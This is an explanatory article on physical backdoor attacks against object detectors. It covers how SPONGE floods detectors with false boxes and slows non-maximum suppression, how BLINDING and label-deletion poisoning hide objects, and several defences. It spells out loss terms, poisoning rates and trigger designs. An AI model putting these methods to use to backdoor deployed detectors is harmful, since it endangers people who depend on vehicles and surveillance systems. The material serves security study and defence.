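# Physical backdoor attacks on object detectors: floods of false detections and blindness to objects

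## Object detectors, backdoors and triggers

An object detector is a program that finds objects in an image. For each one it outputs a rectangle, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a score between 0 and 1. Self-driving cars, surveillance cameras, traffic monitors and robots use detectors, and other software in these systems acts on the output, for example by braking or raising an alarm.

A backdoor is behaviour that somebody plants in an object detector during its training. It stays hidden until a chosen pattern or object, the trigger, comes into the camera's view. *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) described two backdoors that disable a detector outright. When triggered, SPONGE causes overload, in which the detector reports a flood of objects that do not exist. BLINDING causes blindness, in which the detector misses real objects. In the camera trials, a real basketball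 could set off these failures. Both backdoors act on the steps a detector uses to produce its list of objects.

### From candidate boxes to a list of objects

Most detectors first produce far more boxes than there are objects in the picture, then discard nearly all of them. The boxes before this filtering are called candidate boxes.

YOLO is the best-known one-stage design, in which a single pass through one network predicts boxes and classes together. The original version, described in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), divides the image into a 7-by-7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, so it produces 98 candidates for every image, regardless of content. Each candidate has a confidence value, which should be zero if the cell holds no object and should otherwise equal the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted box and the real object's box. IoU is the area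 two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

For each cell, the network also estimates the probability of each class, assuming an object is there. The final score is this probability multiplied by the box's confidence. A box with a confidence of 0.95 and a probability of 0.97 for "car" gets a car score of 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.92.

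Faster R-CNN detects objects in two stages. In the first, a region proposal network looks only for places where an object might be. Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, had it slide over a coarse grid of typically about 2,400 positions and try nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes at each, or about 21,600 boxes per image. Each box gets an objectness score, which estimates whether it contains any known kind of object rather than background. The second stage takes the promising regions (300 per image sufficed in the benchmark runs), assigns a class to each and adjusts its edges. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, point out that one-stage and two-stage detectors both have a large set of scored candidates just before the final clean-up.

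The detector does this clean-up in two steps. It first discards every candidate that scores below a confidence threshold. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates by deleting any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one.

The third family does not use NMS. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) presents DETR, a detector built on the transformer architecture known from language models. DETR outputs a fixed number of predictions, well above the number of objects in a typical picture. During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one prediction, choosing the pairing with the lowest total error in class and position. The correct answer for every leftover prediction is "no object". A second box on the same car therefore counts as a mistake, and the network learns to avoid it. The fixed number of predictions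 was not chosen with backdoors in mind, but it is relevant to overload because it limits how many false boxes the detector can output.

NMS is still in use, though. YOLO26, the current generation of the YOLO family, has one output stage that needs NMS and one that does not. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) present inference without NMS as a main feature of the design. But according to the documentation from Ultralytics, the company that develops YOLO26, prediction uses NMS by default because the stage that needs it is 0.6 to 0.8 points more accurate on the published benchmark. For a 640 × 640 pixel image, that stage produces 8,400 candidates, each with four coordinates and one score per class but no separate objectness score. The other stage returns at most 300 detections.

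All three designs also have to compensate for the background that fills most of any picture, because training would otherwise push almost every score towards zero. Redmon and colleagues gave empty boxes a weight of 0.5 in the loss (the error measure that training reduces) and box coordinates a weight of 5. Ren and colleagues trained on samples of 256 reference boxes per image, at most half of them on objects, and Carion and colleagues cut the weight of "no object" by a factor of ten. Whoever runs the training chooses these settings, which partly determine what the detector treats as an object and what it treats as background.

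### One street frame, start to finish

Suppose a detector produces only ten candidates for a street frame with three objects: a car, a pedestrian, and a bicycle mostly behind a hedge. The confidence threshold is 0.25 and the IoU limit for NMS is 0.70, the values that Ultralytics shows in its online demo of YOLO26.

| Box | Class | Score | Where it lies | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
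| 1 | car | 0.92 | on the car | stays |
| 2 | car | 0.81 | on the car, IoU 0.84 with box 1 | NMS deletes it |
| 3 | car | 0.64 | on the car, IoU 0.81 with box 1 | NMS deletes it |
| 4 | pedestrian | 0.88 | on the pedestrian | stays |
| 5 | pedestrian | 0.57 | on the pedestrian, IoU 0.83 with box 4 | NMS deletes it |
| 6 | pedestrian | 0.41 | on a litter bin | stays |
| 7 | bicycle | 0.19 | on the bicycle | falls below the threshold |
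| 8 | bicycle | 0.12 | on the bicycle | falls below the threshold |
| 9 | car | 0.08 | on a shadow | falls below the threshold |
| 10 | pedestrian | 0.05 | on a tree | falls below the threshold |

The threshold removes boxes 7 to 10. NMS then takes the highest-scoring box left, box 1, and compares the other car boxes with it. Boxes 1 and 2 each measure 200 by 100 pixels, and box 2 sits 8 pixels further right and 5 pixels lower. They share 192 × 95 = 18,240 square pixels and together cover 40,000 − 18,240 = 21,760, so their IoU is 0.84 and NMS removes box 2. It removes box 3 for the same reason. NMS then keeps box 4 and removes box 5, which overlaps it. Box 6 overlaps no other pedestrian box, so it stays, and the final list contains one car and two pedestrians.

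Two of those entries are true positives, correct detections of real objects. The litter bin is a false positive, a reported box with no matching object. The bicycle is a false negative, a real object without a reported box. The detector proposed two boxes for the bicycle, but they were left off the list only because of their low scores. NMS did not remove the false box at the litter bin because it compares boxes only with one another, not with the scene. It therefore keeps a false box that does not overlap other boxes, however many such boxes there are.

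The standard accuracy score for detectors, mean average precision (mAP), combines both kinds of error. Evaluators rank all detections of one class by score and, at each position in the list, calculate the precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of real objects found so far). The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision for that class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. In the final list for the street frame, average precision is 1 for cars, 0 for bicycles and 1 for pedestrians, which gives an mAP of 0.67. The false pedestrian doesn't lower the score because it ranks below the correct detection of the only real pedestrian.

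Now give the litter bin a score of 0.95. It moves to the top of the pedestrian ranking, the average precision for pedestrians drops to 0.5, and mAP drops to 0.50. A false box costs most when its score is high. (On a real benchmark the ranking pools thousands of images, so even a box at 0.41 will usually outrank some correct detection elsewhere.)

IoU also determines whether a detection counts as correct, by measuring how well the predicted box matches the one a human annotator drew around the object. Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, required an IoU of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues by default average the score over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is stricter and gives lower numbers, so mAP values from the two papers are not directly comparable.

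A more serious problem with using mAP to measure attacks is that a low score doesn't show how the detector failed. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) argue in *BadDet+* that mAP can fall because the detector missed objects, but also because it output duplicates, placed boxes badly or confused classes. Determining whether the detector stopped detecting objects requires counting the ones it missed.

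### Triggers and adversarial patches

Zhang and colleagues define a good backdoor in a detector by two conditions on the loss. For effectiveness, the average loss on images with the trigger must exceed the average loss on clean images by at least a margin α. For stealth, the average loss on clean images must stay below a bound β. A buyer who tests the detector on ordinary pictures measures only the loss on clean images, so the test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

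Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial patches, since both may involve a strange printed square in front of a camera. An adversarial patch attacks a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker computes a pattern that exploits the model's existing weaknesses, so the computation determines how the patch looks. In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks the trigger first and then has the model learn a response to it, so the trigger can be almost anything, such as a small chessboard, a picture of a watermelon or a ball.

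Showing the trigger to a clean model measures the effect it has without a backdoor, and any larger effect on a backdoored detector comes from the training. Zhang and colleagues tested a chessboard square covering 1/64 of the image on COCO, a public collection of annotated everyday photographs. The square lowered the mAP of a clean Faster R-CNN from 37.4 to 33.2 (on the usual scale of 0 to 100) and that of a clean YOLOv5 from 35.3 to 32.6. Some loss is unsurprising, since the square can cover objects. Chan and colleagues ran a similar check on triggers meant to make objects disappear, which succeeded less than 5% of the time on clean models.

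Backdoor triggers can be harder for people guarding a real site to recognize than adversarial patches, which tend to look like what they are. A printed trigger, a fixed flat pattern that is the same in every training image, might still catch the eye. But a natural trigger is an everyday object such as a basketball or a T-shirt, and examining it will reveal nothing because the evidence is in the model or its training data.

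### Two kinds of attacker

How much of the training the attacker controls makes a large difference to the risk, and published attacks make two different assumptions about it.

In data poisoning, the attacker changes some of the training images or their labels and has no further influence. Chan and colleagues assume this kind of attack, in which someone posts a doctored dataset online and a victim downloads it and trains a detector in the normal way. The attacker needs little access but depends on the victim's ordinary training to make the detector associate the trigger with the error.

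Under controlled training, the attacker runs the training and can change the loss function. In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, who also inserts the trigger into a small part of the images, 10% by default. The attacker leaves all the labels correct, so checking the annotations would turn up no errors. The harm comes from an added loss term that rewards the wrong output whenever the trigger is present. Such an attacker could be a company that trains models for others, or anyone who uploads a finished model for download.

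Assuming that the attacker controls training is a stronger assumption than assuming they can only poison data, but some evidence suggests that attacks need this control to work well. Dunnett and colleagues compared their attack, which changes the loss, with earlier ones that only poison data. In these tests, the trigger was meant to make the detector miss the object carrying it. With Faster R-CNN on COCO, an earlier poisoning attack succeeded on 44% of the objects and reduced the detector's normal accuracy from 37.0 to 20.4 mAP. Their attack succeeded on 98% and left the mAP at 36.1. Poisoning a larger share of the images did not fix the older attacks' failures.

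But on DINO, a transformer detector, the same poisoning attack succeeded on 98% of the objects, matching theirs, though it reduced normal accuracy somewhat more. So poisoning alone is unreliable, though it works very well on some detectors. None of these tests covered blindness across a whole image, so the results for overload and blindness under controlled training may not hold for an attacker who can only tamper with a dataset.

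### What earlier backdoors could do

Chan and colleagues were the first to systematically describe what an attacker might use a backdoor in a detector for. They defined four goals and tested each on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, using two photo datasets, COCO and the smaller PASCAL VOC. The target class was always "person". The success rates below are ranges across the four combinations of detector and dataset, and a box counts as detected if its score is above 0.5.

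| Goal | What the attacker does to the labels | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generate an object | adds a false "person" box around the trigger | 95–98% |
| Misclassify one region | relabels the object that carries the trigger as "person" | 59–88% |
| Misclassify all objects | relabels every object in the image as "person" | 47–76% |
| Make an object disappear | deletes the box of the person who carries the trigger | 55–80% |

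Generating an object is the easiest attack, plausibly because, as Chan and colleagues suggest, the network only has to learn what the trigger looks like, as if it were another kind of person. To make a person disappear, the trigger has to cancel the features of a human figure that is still visible. The boxes that vanished had average scores below 0.22, while people without the trigger averaged above 0.75, so these people disappeared through low scores, as the bicycle did in the street frame. Dunnett and colleagues accordingly treat disappearance as a special case of misclassification, with "background" as the wrong class.

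Reported success rates for misclassifying a region may overstate the attack's effect. A detector can output two boxes for one object, and a success rate that counts only the wrong label ignores a correct label on the other box. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated this attack on COCO with Faster R-CNN, it succeeded on more than 99% of objects, but the detector still reported the true class for 45% of them. Software that receives both "stop sign" and "person" for the same spot might still react correctly.

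In three of the four attacks, the damage stays close to the trigger. When Chan and colleagues targeted a single object, they put the trigger on it, and when they generated a false person, it appeared exactly where the trigger was. The fourth attack misclassifies all objects in an image using one trigger, and the trigger's position hardly mattered. The attack succeeded on 61.5% of objects (Faster R-CNN on VOC) with the trigger in the top left corner and on 58.9% with it at a random place. Every object still kept its box, so a car that mistook other cars for persons could still brake for them.

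Like that attack, overload and blindness affect the whole image wherever the trigger is, but they act on the boxes instead of the labels. In the street frame, one basketball at the kerb could surround the car and the pedestrian with false boxes, or push both their scores below 0.25.

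## How a trigger floods a detector, and what the flood costs in time

For a basketball at the kerb to trigger false boxes all around a car, the detector must score background such as the road and the hedge high when the ball is in view. It must still score them low otherwise, as any working detector does. Zhang and colleagues train both responses into one network at the same time, with a separate loss for each.

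### Training for two opposite goals

Zhang and colleagues train the detector to minimize a weighted sum of two losses. The normal loss measures the detector's errors on clean images. The backdoor loss applies to images that contain the trigger, and it falls as the detector outputs more false boxes. Their starting formulation is more direct: maximize the ordinary error on triggered images while keeping the error on clean images at its minimum. That puts one optimization inside another, which is hard to solve for a large network, so they use the weighted sum instead.

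Too much weight on the backdoor lowers accuracy on clean images, which a buyer might notice, while too little leaves the trigger with no effect. A ratio that suits the start of training may also be wrong later, so Zhang and colleagues adjust the weights during training with the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012.

The gradient of a loss describes how the loss changes as each network parameter changes, and training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. MGDA computes a gradient for each of the two losses, then picks two non-negative weights that sum to 1 and make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible.

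An example with two parameters shows why this helps. Suppose the backdoor loss has the gradient (3, 1) and the normal loss has (−1, 1). The gradients have opposite signs for the first parameter and the same sign for the second. Equal weights give a combined gradient of (1, 1). A step against it lowers the backdoor loss at a rate of 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4, but lowers the normal loss at a rate of −1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 0, so the detector stops improving on clean images. MGDA gives the backdoor loss a weight of 0.25 and the normal loss 0.75. The combined gradient is then (0, 1), and a step against it lowers both losses at a rate of 1.

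The backdoor's gradient was longer and got the smaller weight, which keeps it from overwhelming the normal training. MGDA finds a useful step unless some weighting makes the two gradients cancel completely, as when they point in exactly opposite directions.

### How the loss produces a flood

The backdoor loss for SPONGE has three terms. The term with the largest weight, 0.6, sums objectness, the probability that a region contains an object, over all regions of the triggered image. Training increases this sum. As a result, a one-stage detector produces many extra boxes with low confidence. In a two-stage detector, the region proposal network passes many more regions to the second stage.

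Most of these extra boxes would not reach the final list. A patch of road with an objectness of 0.90 but a probability of only 0.20 for "car" scores 0.18, below a confidence threshold of 0.25. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a class term with a weight of 0.3, meant to raise the class probability of selected candidates. With a class probability of 0.60, the same patch scores 0.54 and passes the threshold.

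NMS would still delete many of the false boxes because they overlap. The last term, with a weight of 0.1, counters this by making the boxes smaller. It is the average, over the selected candidates, of the squared fraction of the image that each box covers, and training lowers this average.

In the street frame, for example, NMS deleted one of boxes 1 and 2 on the car. If both boxes shrink from 200 by 100 pixels to 20 by 10 but keep their centres, which are 8 pixels apart horizontally and 5 vertically, they share only 12 × 5 = 60 square pixels and together cover 340. Their IoU falls from 0.84 to 0.18, so NMS keeps both. Smaller boxes also leave room in the image for more boxes.

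Zhang and colleagues tested the terms by removing them one at a time from the attack on YOLOv5 with COCO. The objectness term mattered most. Accuracy on triggered images recovered by about 9% without the box-size term and by about 12% without the class term. They did not repeat the test for processing time, where the box-size term could easily matter more, since much of its purpose is to make NMS take longer.

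### A sign error in the class term

The published formula for the class term has the opposite effect to the one Zhang and colleagues describe. For a box with class probability c, the term is −log(1 − c), apart from a safeguard against taking the logarithm of zero. It rises with confidence, from 0.11 when c is 0.1 to 2.30 when c is 0.9. Training minimizes a total loss that includes this term with a plus sign, so the formula as written would make the detector less confident about its boxes when the trigger is present, which is closer to blindness than to overload. The signs of the other two terms are correct.

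This is probably an error in the paper rather than in the experiments. If the code had followed the formula, removing the class term should have let more false boxes through and made the attack stronger, but the attack got weaker.

The formula has two obvious repairs. Changing the plus sign to a minus pushes hardest on boxes that are already confident, while keeping the plus sign and replacing 1 − c with c pushes hardest on low-confidence boxes, which still have to cross the threshold. Anyone reproducing SPONGE from the formulas has to guess which version produced the results.

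*Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) had earlier used a term with the same purpose and a correct sign, in an attack that needs no backdoor. The attack minimizes the confidence threshold minus the candidate's score. With a threshold of 0.25, raising a candidate from 0.10 to 0.20 reduces its loss from 0.15 to 0.05. The term counts only candidates that fail the threshold, so boxes that already pass do not affect it.

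### How much work NMS has to do

Zhang and colleagues say that SPONGE exploits the "factorial time complexity" of NMS. Shapira and colleagues made the same claim two years earlier, with reasoning that is correct except for its last step.

In the worst case, no two boxes overlap enough for NMS to delete one, so each round compares the highest-scoring remaining box with all the others and keeps only that box. With n boxes, the first round makes n − 1 comparisons, the second n − 2, and so on down to zero. These add up to n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so the work grows with the square of n, not factorially.

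| Boxes entering NMS | Most comparisons NMS can make |
|---|---|
| 10 | 45 |
| 20 | 190 |
| 300 | 44,850 |
| 8,400 | about 35 million |
| 25,200 | about 317 million |

For 20 boxes, the factorial is about 2.4 billion billion. A computer making a billion comparisons a second would need 77 years for that many, and detectors routinely handle more than 20 boxes. The last row is the maximum for YOLOv5, which predicts three boxes per cell on grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 for a 640-pixel image. The row above it is the number of candidates YOLO26 produces at the same image size.

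*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow AI systems down, describes the computation needed for non-maximum suppression (NMS) as roughly quadratic in the number of boxes. This is a weakness because ten times as many boxes can require a hundred times as many comparisons.

Processing time rises much less steeply than the number of comparisons, because graphics processors (GPUs) make many comparisons at once and the rest of the detector takes as long as before. One attack in the survey, Groundswell, raised the number of candidates on a small YOLOv5 from 101 to about 19,000. The maximum number of comparisons rose about 36,000-fold, but the time per image rose only 2.7-fold, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. A count of comparisons can show that a delay is possible, but its length has to be measured on real hardware.

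### Measured delays

Zhang and colleagues timed clean detectors and detectors under SPONGE on a CPU and two GPUs, the RTX 3090 and RTX 4090. The times are averages per image on COCO, and the last column gives the slowdown on VOC.

| Detector | Device | No attack | SPONGE | Slowdown, COCO | Slowdown, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | CPU | 99.3 ms | 691.2 ms | 7.0× | 6.8× |
| YOLOv5 | RTX 3090 | 6.3 ms | 137.5 ms | 21.8× | 19.8× |
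| YOLOv5 | RTX 4090 | 5.1 ms | 114.3 ms | 22.4× | 20.8× |
| Faster R-CNN | CPU | 1,937.5 ms | 20,410.1 ms | 10.5× | 9.4× |
| Faster R-CNN | RTX 3090 | 94.4 ms | 864.2 ms | 9.2× | 9.1× |
| Faster R-CNN | RTX 4090 | 77.0 ms | 753.8 ms | 9.8× | 9.9× |

The paper summarizes these results as an average delay of about 7 to 10 times, which obscures the largest slowdowns. It averages each detector's milliseconds over all three devices, so the slow CPU dominates. Without the attack, YOLOv5 on COCO takes a total of 110.7 milliseconds across the three devices, 99.3 of them on the CPU. The attack raises the average from 36.9 to 314.3 milliseconds, a ratio of 8.5, which is close to the slowdown on the CPU and far below the roughly 22 times on either GPU.

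Zhang and colleagues wrongly give the mean speed of YOLOv5 under attack on COCO as 17.4 frames per second. That is the sum of the speeds on the three devices (1.4, 7.3 and 8.7), and their mean is 5.8.

The slowdown ratios are large on the GPU partly because the clean detector runs so fast there. SPONGE added 592 milliseconds on the CPU and only 131 on the RTX 3090, even though the ratio was three times as high on the GPU. Gu and colleagues give a formula for this effect. If one stage normally takes a share f of the total time and an attack makes that stage A times slower, the whole process takes 1 + f(A − 1) times as long. When A is 100, the whole process takes about 6 times as long if the stage normally takes 5% of the time, and about twice as long if it takes 1%.

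For a live camera, whether the detector finishes before the next frame arrives matters more than how many times slower it becomes. At 30 frames per second, it has 33 milliseconds per image. Without an attack, only YOLOv5 on the two GPUs meets that deadline, and under SPONGE it misses it on both datasets. Because Faster R-CNN on a CPU is already too slow at 2 seconds per image, its slowdown to 20 seconds hardly matters for a 30-frame camera.

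At 137.5 milliseconds per image, about four new frames arrive while the detector processes one. The system can skip three of them. If it processes every frame instead, it is about a second behind the camera after ten images, and the gap keeps growing while the trigger stays in view.

It isn't clear how much of the added time comes from NMS. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many candidates entered NMS, which implementation they used, or whether it ran on the GPU or the CPU. Faster R-CNN's second stage could also add time, because it processes each proposed region.

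### Slowing down a clean detector

An attacker can also flood NMS in a detector that nobody has tampered with. Shapira and colleagues computed a single pattern of small pixel changes that slows the detector when added to any frame. Like SPONGE's loss, theirs raises scores and shrinks boxes. It also has a term that preserves the boxes of real objects, so the slowdown goes unnoticed for longer.

The pattern, computed from 1,500 driving images, raised processing time by 45% on 500 others, and the detector still found 77% of the objects it had found before. In a test on video, the detector slowed from about 40 frames per second to about 16. Random noise of the same strength didn't work and even shortened the time spent on non-maximum suppression.

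However, a larger flood can leave fewer of the real objects detected. In one setting, NMS processed 19,200 candidates and only 18% of the original objects survived. In another, it processed 13,800 and 56% survived. SPONGE is not designed to preserve the real detections, and accuracy falls sharply along with speed.

*Overload* (2023) presents a similar attack for small devices, without a backdoor. It found that NMS running time on GPUs depends mainly on the number of objects entering NMS. The attack concentrates on areas of the image where it can create more false objects with less computation. Gu and colleagues cite a tenfold increase in processing time for a single image. That figure and the 45% for Phantom Sponges come from different hardware and settings, so they don't show which attack is stronger, and neither can be compared directly with SPONGE.

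All of these attacks require the attacker to change the detector's input at the moment of the attack. To do that digitally, the attacker has to alter the images between the camera and the detector. Some researchers have used projectors instead, and Gu and colleagues report delays of up to 8.1 seconds in one such test, DetStorm. With a backdoor, the attacker does the difficult work during training and afterwards needs only the trigger object.

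Attacks on clean detectors also have to be tailored to the specific detector. According to Gu and colleagues, Monteuuis and colleagues independently re-tested four attacks, including Phantom Sponges and *Overload*, on 15 YOLO models and 7 hardware platforms. The attacks didn't transfer to other YOLO versions or model sizes. The fixed pattern from Phantom Sponges didn't even transfer from one driving dataset to another.

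That is much less of a problem for a backdoor, because the attacker trains the network that the victim will use. The re-test is therefore weak evidence about whether SPONGE would produce its flood. Its findings on hardware and software limits are still relevant, because the same NMS code processes the boxes in either case.

### Limits on the slowdown

The detector's design limits how much delay a flood can cause. According to the re-test, YOLOv5 passes at most about 25,000 candidates to NMS, and YOLOv8 about 8,000. Because NMS compares candidates in pairs, YOLOv8's maximum number of comparisons is about a ninth of YOLOv5's. With NMS running on a CPU, the attacks could push the delay to 2 seconds on YOLOv5, but it stayed below half a second on YOLOv8.

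Monteuuis and colleagues concluded that, on GPUs, an attack couldn't produce enough candidates to exceed a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds. They based this on timing NMS with artificial sets of boxes and didn't run every attack on every device. The SPONGE results are hard to reconcile with their conclusion, since YOLOv5 took 131 milliseconds longer on an RTX 3090. In the SPONGE test, NMS may have run on the CPU, or other steps after the network may have taken some of the time. Because details of the setup are missing, the roughly 22-fold slowdown can't be assumed for a current installation.

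The Ultralytics library also passes at most 30,000 candidates to NMS, which has no effect on models that produce fewer, and returns at most 300 detections by default. When processing a batch of images, it stops once a time limit has passed, which bounds the delay but leaves the remaining images without results.

Gu and colleagues point out that the limit of 300 detections does not speed up NMS during a flood. The software completes all its comparisons before it shortens the list. If it stopped as soon as it had accepted 300 boxes, 25,200 candidates would require at most about 7.5 million comparisons instead of 317 million.

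Monteuuis and colleagues lowered the limit on output boxes from 300 to 10, and the number of boxes in the output fell from between 152 and 300 to between 6 and 8. A limit of 10 guarantees at most 10 boxes, whatever happened before, so the drop doesn't show that the attack was defeated. The number of output boxes also doesn't measure how long NMS took.

Limiting the number of boxes that enter NMS would cap the number of comparisons. Keeping only the 1,000 highest-scoring candidates, for example, would allow at most 499,500. Gu and colleagues found no study that measured NMS time under attack with different limits. A limit can also reduce accuracy, because a crowded street may contain more real objects than the limit allows, and confident false boxes can displace real ones during an attack.

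### Detectors without NMS

A detector that doesn't use NMS avoids this delay. DETR's network, for example, does the same amount of work whether its predictions describe real objects or background. YOLO26 also avoids the delay when it runs with its NMS-free output stage.

In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested flooding attacks on three such detectors, YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR (a faster relative of DETR), running on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for vehicles and robots. The attack added a fixed pattern to each frame of driving video, changing each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255. It did not use a backdoor.

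The detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal, but they reported more objects. This slowed down the tracker, the program that runs next and follows objects from one frame to the next. The tracker compares every new detection with every object it is already following, so false detections create extra work. The table shows the results for 593 frames with ByteTrack, a common tracker.

| Detector | Detections per frame, clean → attacked | Tracker time | Detector and tracker together |
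|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | 6.0 → 9.1 | 1.25× | 1.11× |
| YOLOv10 | 5.9 → 14.2 | 1.59× | 1.24× |
| RT-DETR | 22.8 → 65.4 | 2.22× | 1.22× |

These delays are small, and in a related test with ByteTrack and a pattern of the same strength, no frame missed the 33-millisecond deadline. With a pattern four times as strong, YOLOv10 reported 238 objects per frame, the detector and ByteTrack together took 6.9 times as long, and 62% of frames missed the deadline. With another tracker, OC-SORT, the total time was 13.5 times normal and every frame missed the deadline.

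A backdoor might come closer to the stronger attack, because its attacker changes the network and doesn't have to keep the pixel changes small. A flood that fills most of a detector's 300 output slots seems possible, but this is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues tested SPONGE only on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which both rely on NMS. The attack would also need some changes, since YOLO26 has no separate objectness score to raise and shrinking boxes helps little when there is no NMS to avoid.

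False detections therefore remain a threat without NMS, up to the detector's fixed number of outputs. The delay inside the detector disappears, and any remaining delay depends on the software that receives the boxes. A tracker may keep false objects in memory for many frames after their last detection, so its workload can grow over time. Gu and colleagues tested an earlier attack called SlowTrack and report that the number of objects in ByteTrack's memory rose from about 20 to 1,678 on average, and tracking time rose from 3.3 to 139.9 milliseconds.

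### Defences against the delay

Recent defences either prevent the false boxes or limit the work they cause. *Can't Slow me Down*, a 2024 paper, takes the first approach by training the detector on attacked images so that it learns to ignore false objects in the background. Gu and colleagues cite results in which this defence raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second on a Jetson Orin NX. The defence suits people who train their own detectors, but it offers little to a buyer whose supplier planted the backdoor, because that supplier runs the training.

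Cleaning the image before detection also worked well against the four attacks in the re-test. An image-purifying program brought the number of boxes reported by a small YOLOv8 back to the normal 5, and JPEG compression did nearly as well against three of the attacks. Both probably work by disturbing the fine pixel patterns these attacks depend on. A real basketball is still recognizable after compression, so there is little reason to expect the same result against a natural trigger.

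Limiting work is more promising against a backdoor, because the limits apply whatever causes the flood. TrackShield, a defence for ByteTrack, limits how many detections and remembered objects the tracker compares, and deletes objects that are probably false. Against the SlowTrack attack, it reduced tracking time from 139.9 to 6.3 milliseconds and the share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline from 100% to 0.7%. It did not restore tracking accuracy.

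In the TrackFlood tests, Gu and colleagues tried a simpler limit on the number of detections that reach the tracker. With RT-DETR, a maximum of 10 reduced the slowdown from 1.08 to 1.01 times, but let through only 42% of the normal detections on clean video. With YOLO26, a maximum of 5 reduced the slowdown from 1.17 to 1.03 times and let through 67% of them. These are large losses of normal detections for removing small delays, though a limit might be more worthwhile against a larger flood.

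Gu and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows about the limit could give false objects higher scores than real ones. SPONGE's class term is already intended to raise the scores of false boxes. With a limit of 10, the tracker could finish on time and still receive ten false boxes and none for a real car.

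## How a trigger makes a detector miss objects

A detector leaves an object off its list when every box on that object scores below the confidence threshold. The detector missed the bicycle in the street frame for this reason, without any attack. BLINDING is meant to make the detector miss everything in view whenever the trigger appears. Zhang and colleagues train it the same way as SPONGE but with a different backdoor loss.

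### Two terms that lower every score

The backdoor loss for BLINDING has two terms. One, the objectness term, is the same sum over all regions of the triggered image that SPONGE uses, but training lowers the sum instead of raising it. Most of the background already has an objectness near zero, so this mainly affects real objects.

The class term uses entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the classes. It is the sum of −p log p over all classes, where p is the probability of each class. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Training pushes it towards that maximum, where each of the 80 classes in COCO would have a probability of 1/80.

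Here is what the two terms do to one box on a car if both work perfectly, and what each would do alone:

| Case | Objectness | Probability of "car" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Only objectness falls | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Only the class probability spreads out | 0.90 | 1/80 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.05 | 1/80 | 0.0006 |

With a threshold of 0.25, either change alone would hide the car. Using both helps when training only partly succeeds. If objectness falls only to 0.45 and the probability of "car" only to 0.50, the score is 0.225 and the car still disappears, although neither of these smaller changes would have hidden it alone. Zhang and colleagues found that both terms contributed to the attack.

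The full backdoor loss is 0.6 times the objectness sum minus 0.3 times the average entropy. For this one box, entropy rises from 0.42 (if the other 79 classes share the remaining 0.05 equally) to 4.38, and the loss falls from 0.41 to −1.28. Unlike the class term in SPONGE, this formula has the right signs for its stated purpose.

Zhang and colleagues derive the entropy term from a different quantity, the variety of labels that the detector gives to objects of the same true class. Their argument that more variety means less confidence doesn't always hold. A detector could label one car "bus" and another "boat", each with a probability of 0.99, and both boxes would easily pass the threshold. Because the variety is computed from final labels, it has no useful gradient, so they replace it with the average entropy of each object's own label probabilities. This suits the attack better because it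 acts on the confidence of each box.

A second problem is that the 1/80 figure holds only if the class probabilities for a box add up to 1, but YOLO scores each class independently, as Dunnett and colleagues point out in explaining their own attack. The entropy of an independent yes-or-no score is highest at 0.5. A box with an objectness of 0.90 and a class probability of 0.50 would score 0.45 and stay on the list, so the attack would have to rely almost entirely on the objectness term to remove it. The formula doesn't show how Zhang and colleagues calculated entropy for YOLOv5. For newer detectors without an objectness score, such as YOLO26, pushing every class score to 0.5 would produce a flood of false detections, so an attacker would have to lower the class scores directly.

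In Faster R-CNN the class term probably matters more, because the final score comes from the second stage. Objectness only determines which regions reach that stage. The detector selects the highest-ranked regions even if all of them have low objectness, so lowering every objectness value equally would change nothing. The second stage's probabilities add up to 1 across 80 classes and a background class. Spreading them evenly gives each class 1/81, or about 0.01, which is well below the threshold.

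### Hiding one object by deleting its label

Most research on disappearing objects concerns local disappearance, in which the detector misses only the object that carries the trigger or is next to it. *ODPure* (2026), for example, defines a disappearance attack as one that suppresses the detection of a targeted object. An attacker can achieve this without changing the training loss.

The simplest way to make a trigger hide objects is to delete their labels from the training data. To hide people, Chan and colleagues edited 20% of the training images. They put a half-transparent chessboard, 29 by 29 pixels, in the top left corner of each person's box, then deleted every "person" box from those images' annotations and kept the boxes of all other objects.

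The victim trains on the edited data as usual. When the detector reports one of the unlabelled people, the loss counts this as a false detection because the annotations show only background there. People in the other images still have their labels, so the detector learns to omit a box only when the chessboard is present. In the tests, more than 80% of the boxes that vanished had scores below 0.15. Placing the chessboard at a random position inside the box instead of in the corner worked about as well when training also used random positions.

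Chan and colleagues also expected the trigger to make a hidden person's class probabilities more even, which raises their entropy, and based part of a defence on this. The higher entropy is a side effect of deleting labels, whereas BLINDING trains the detector to produce it directly.

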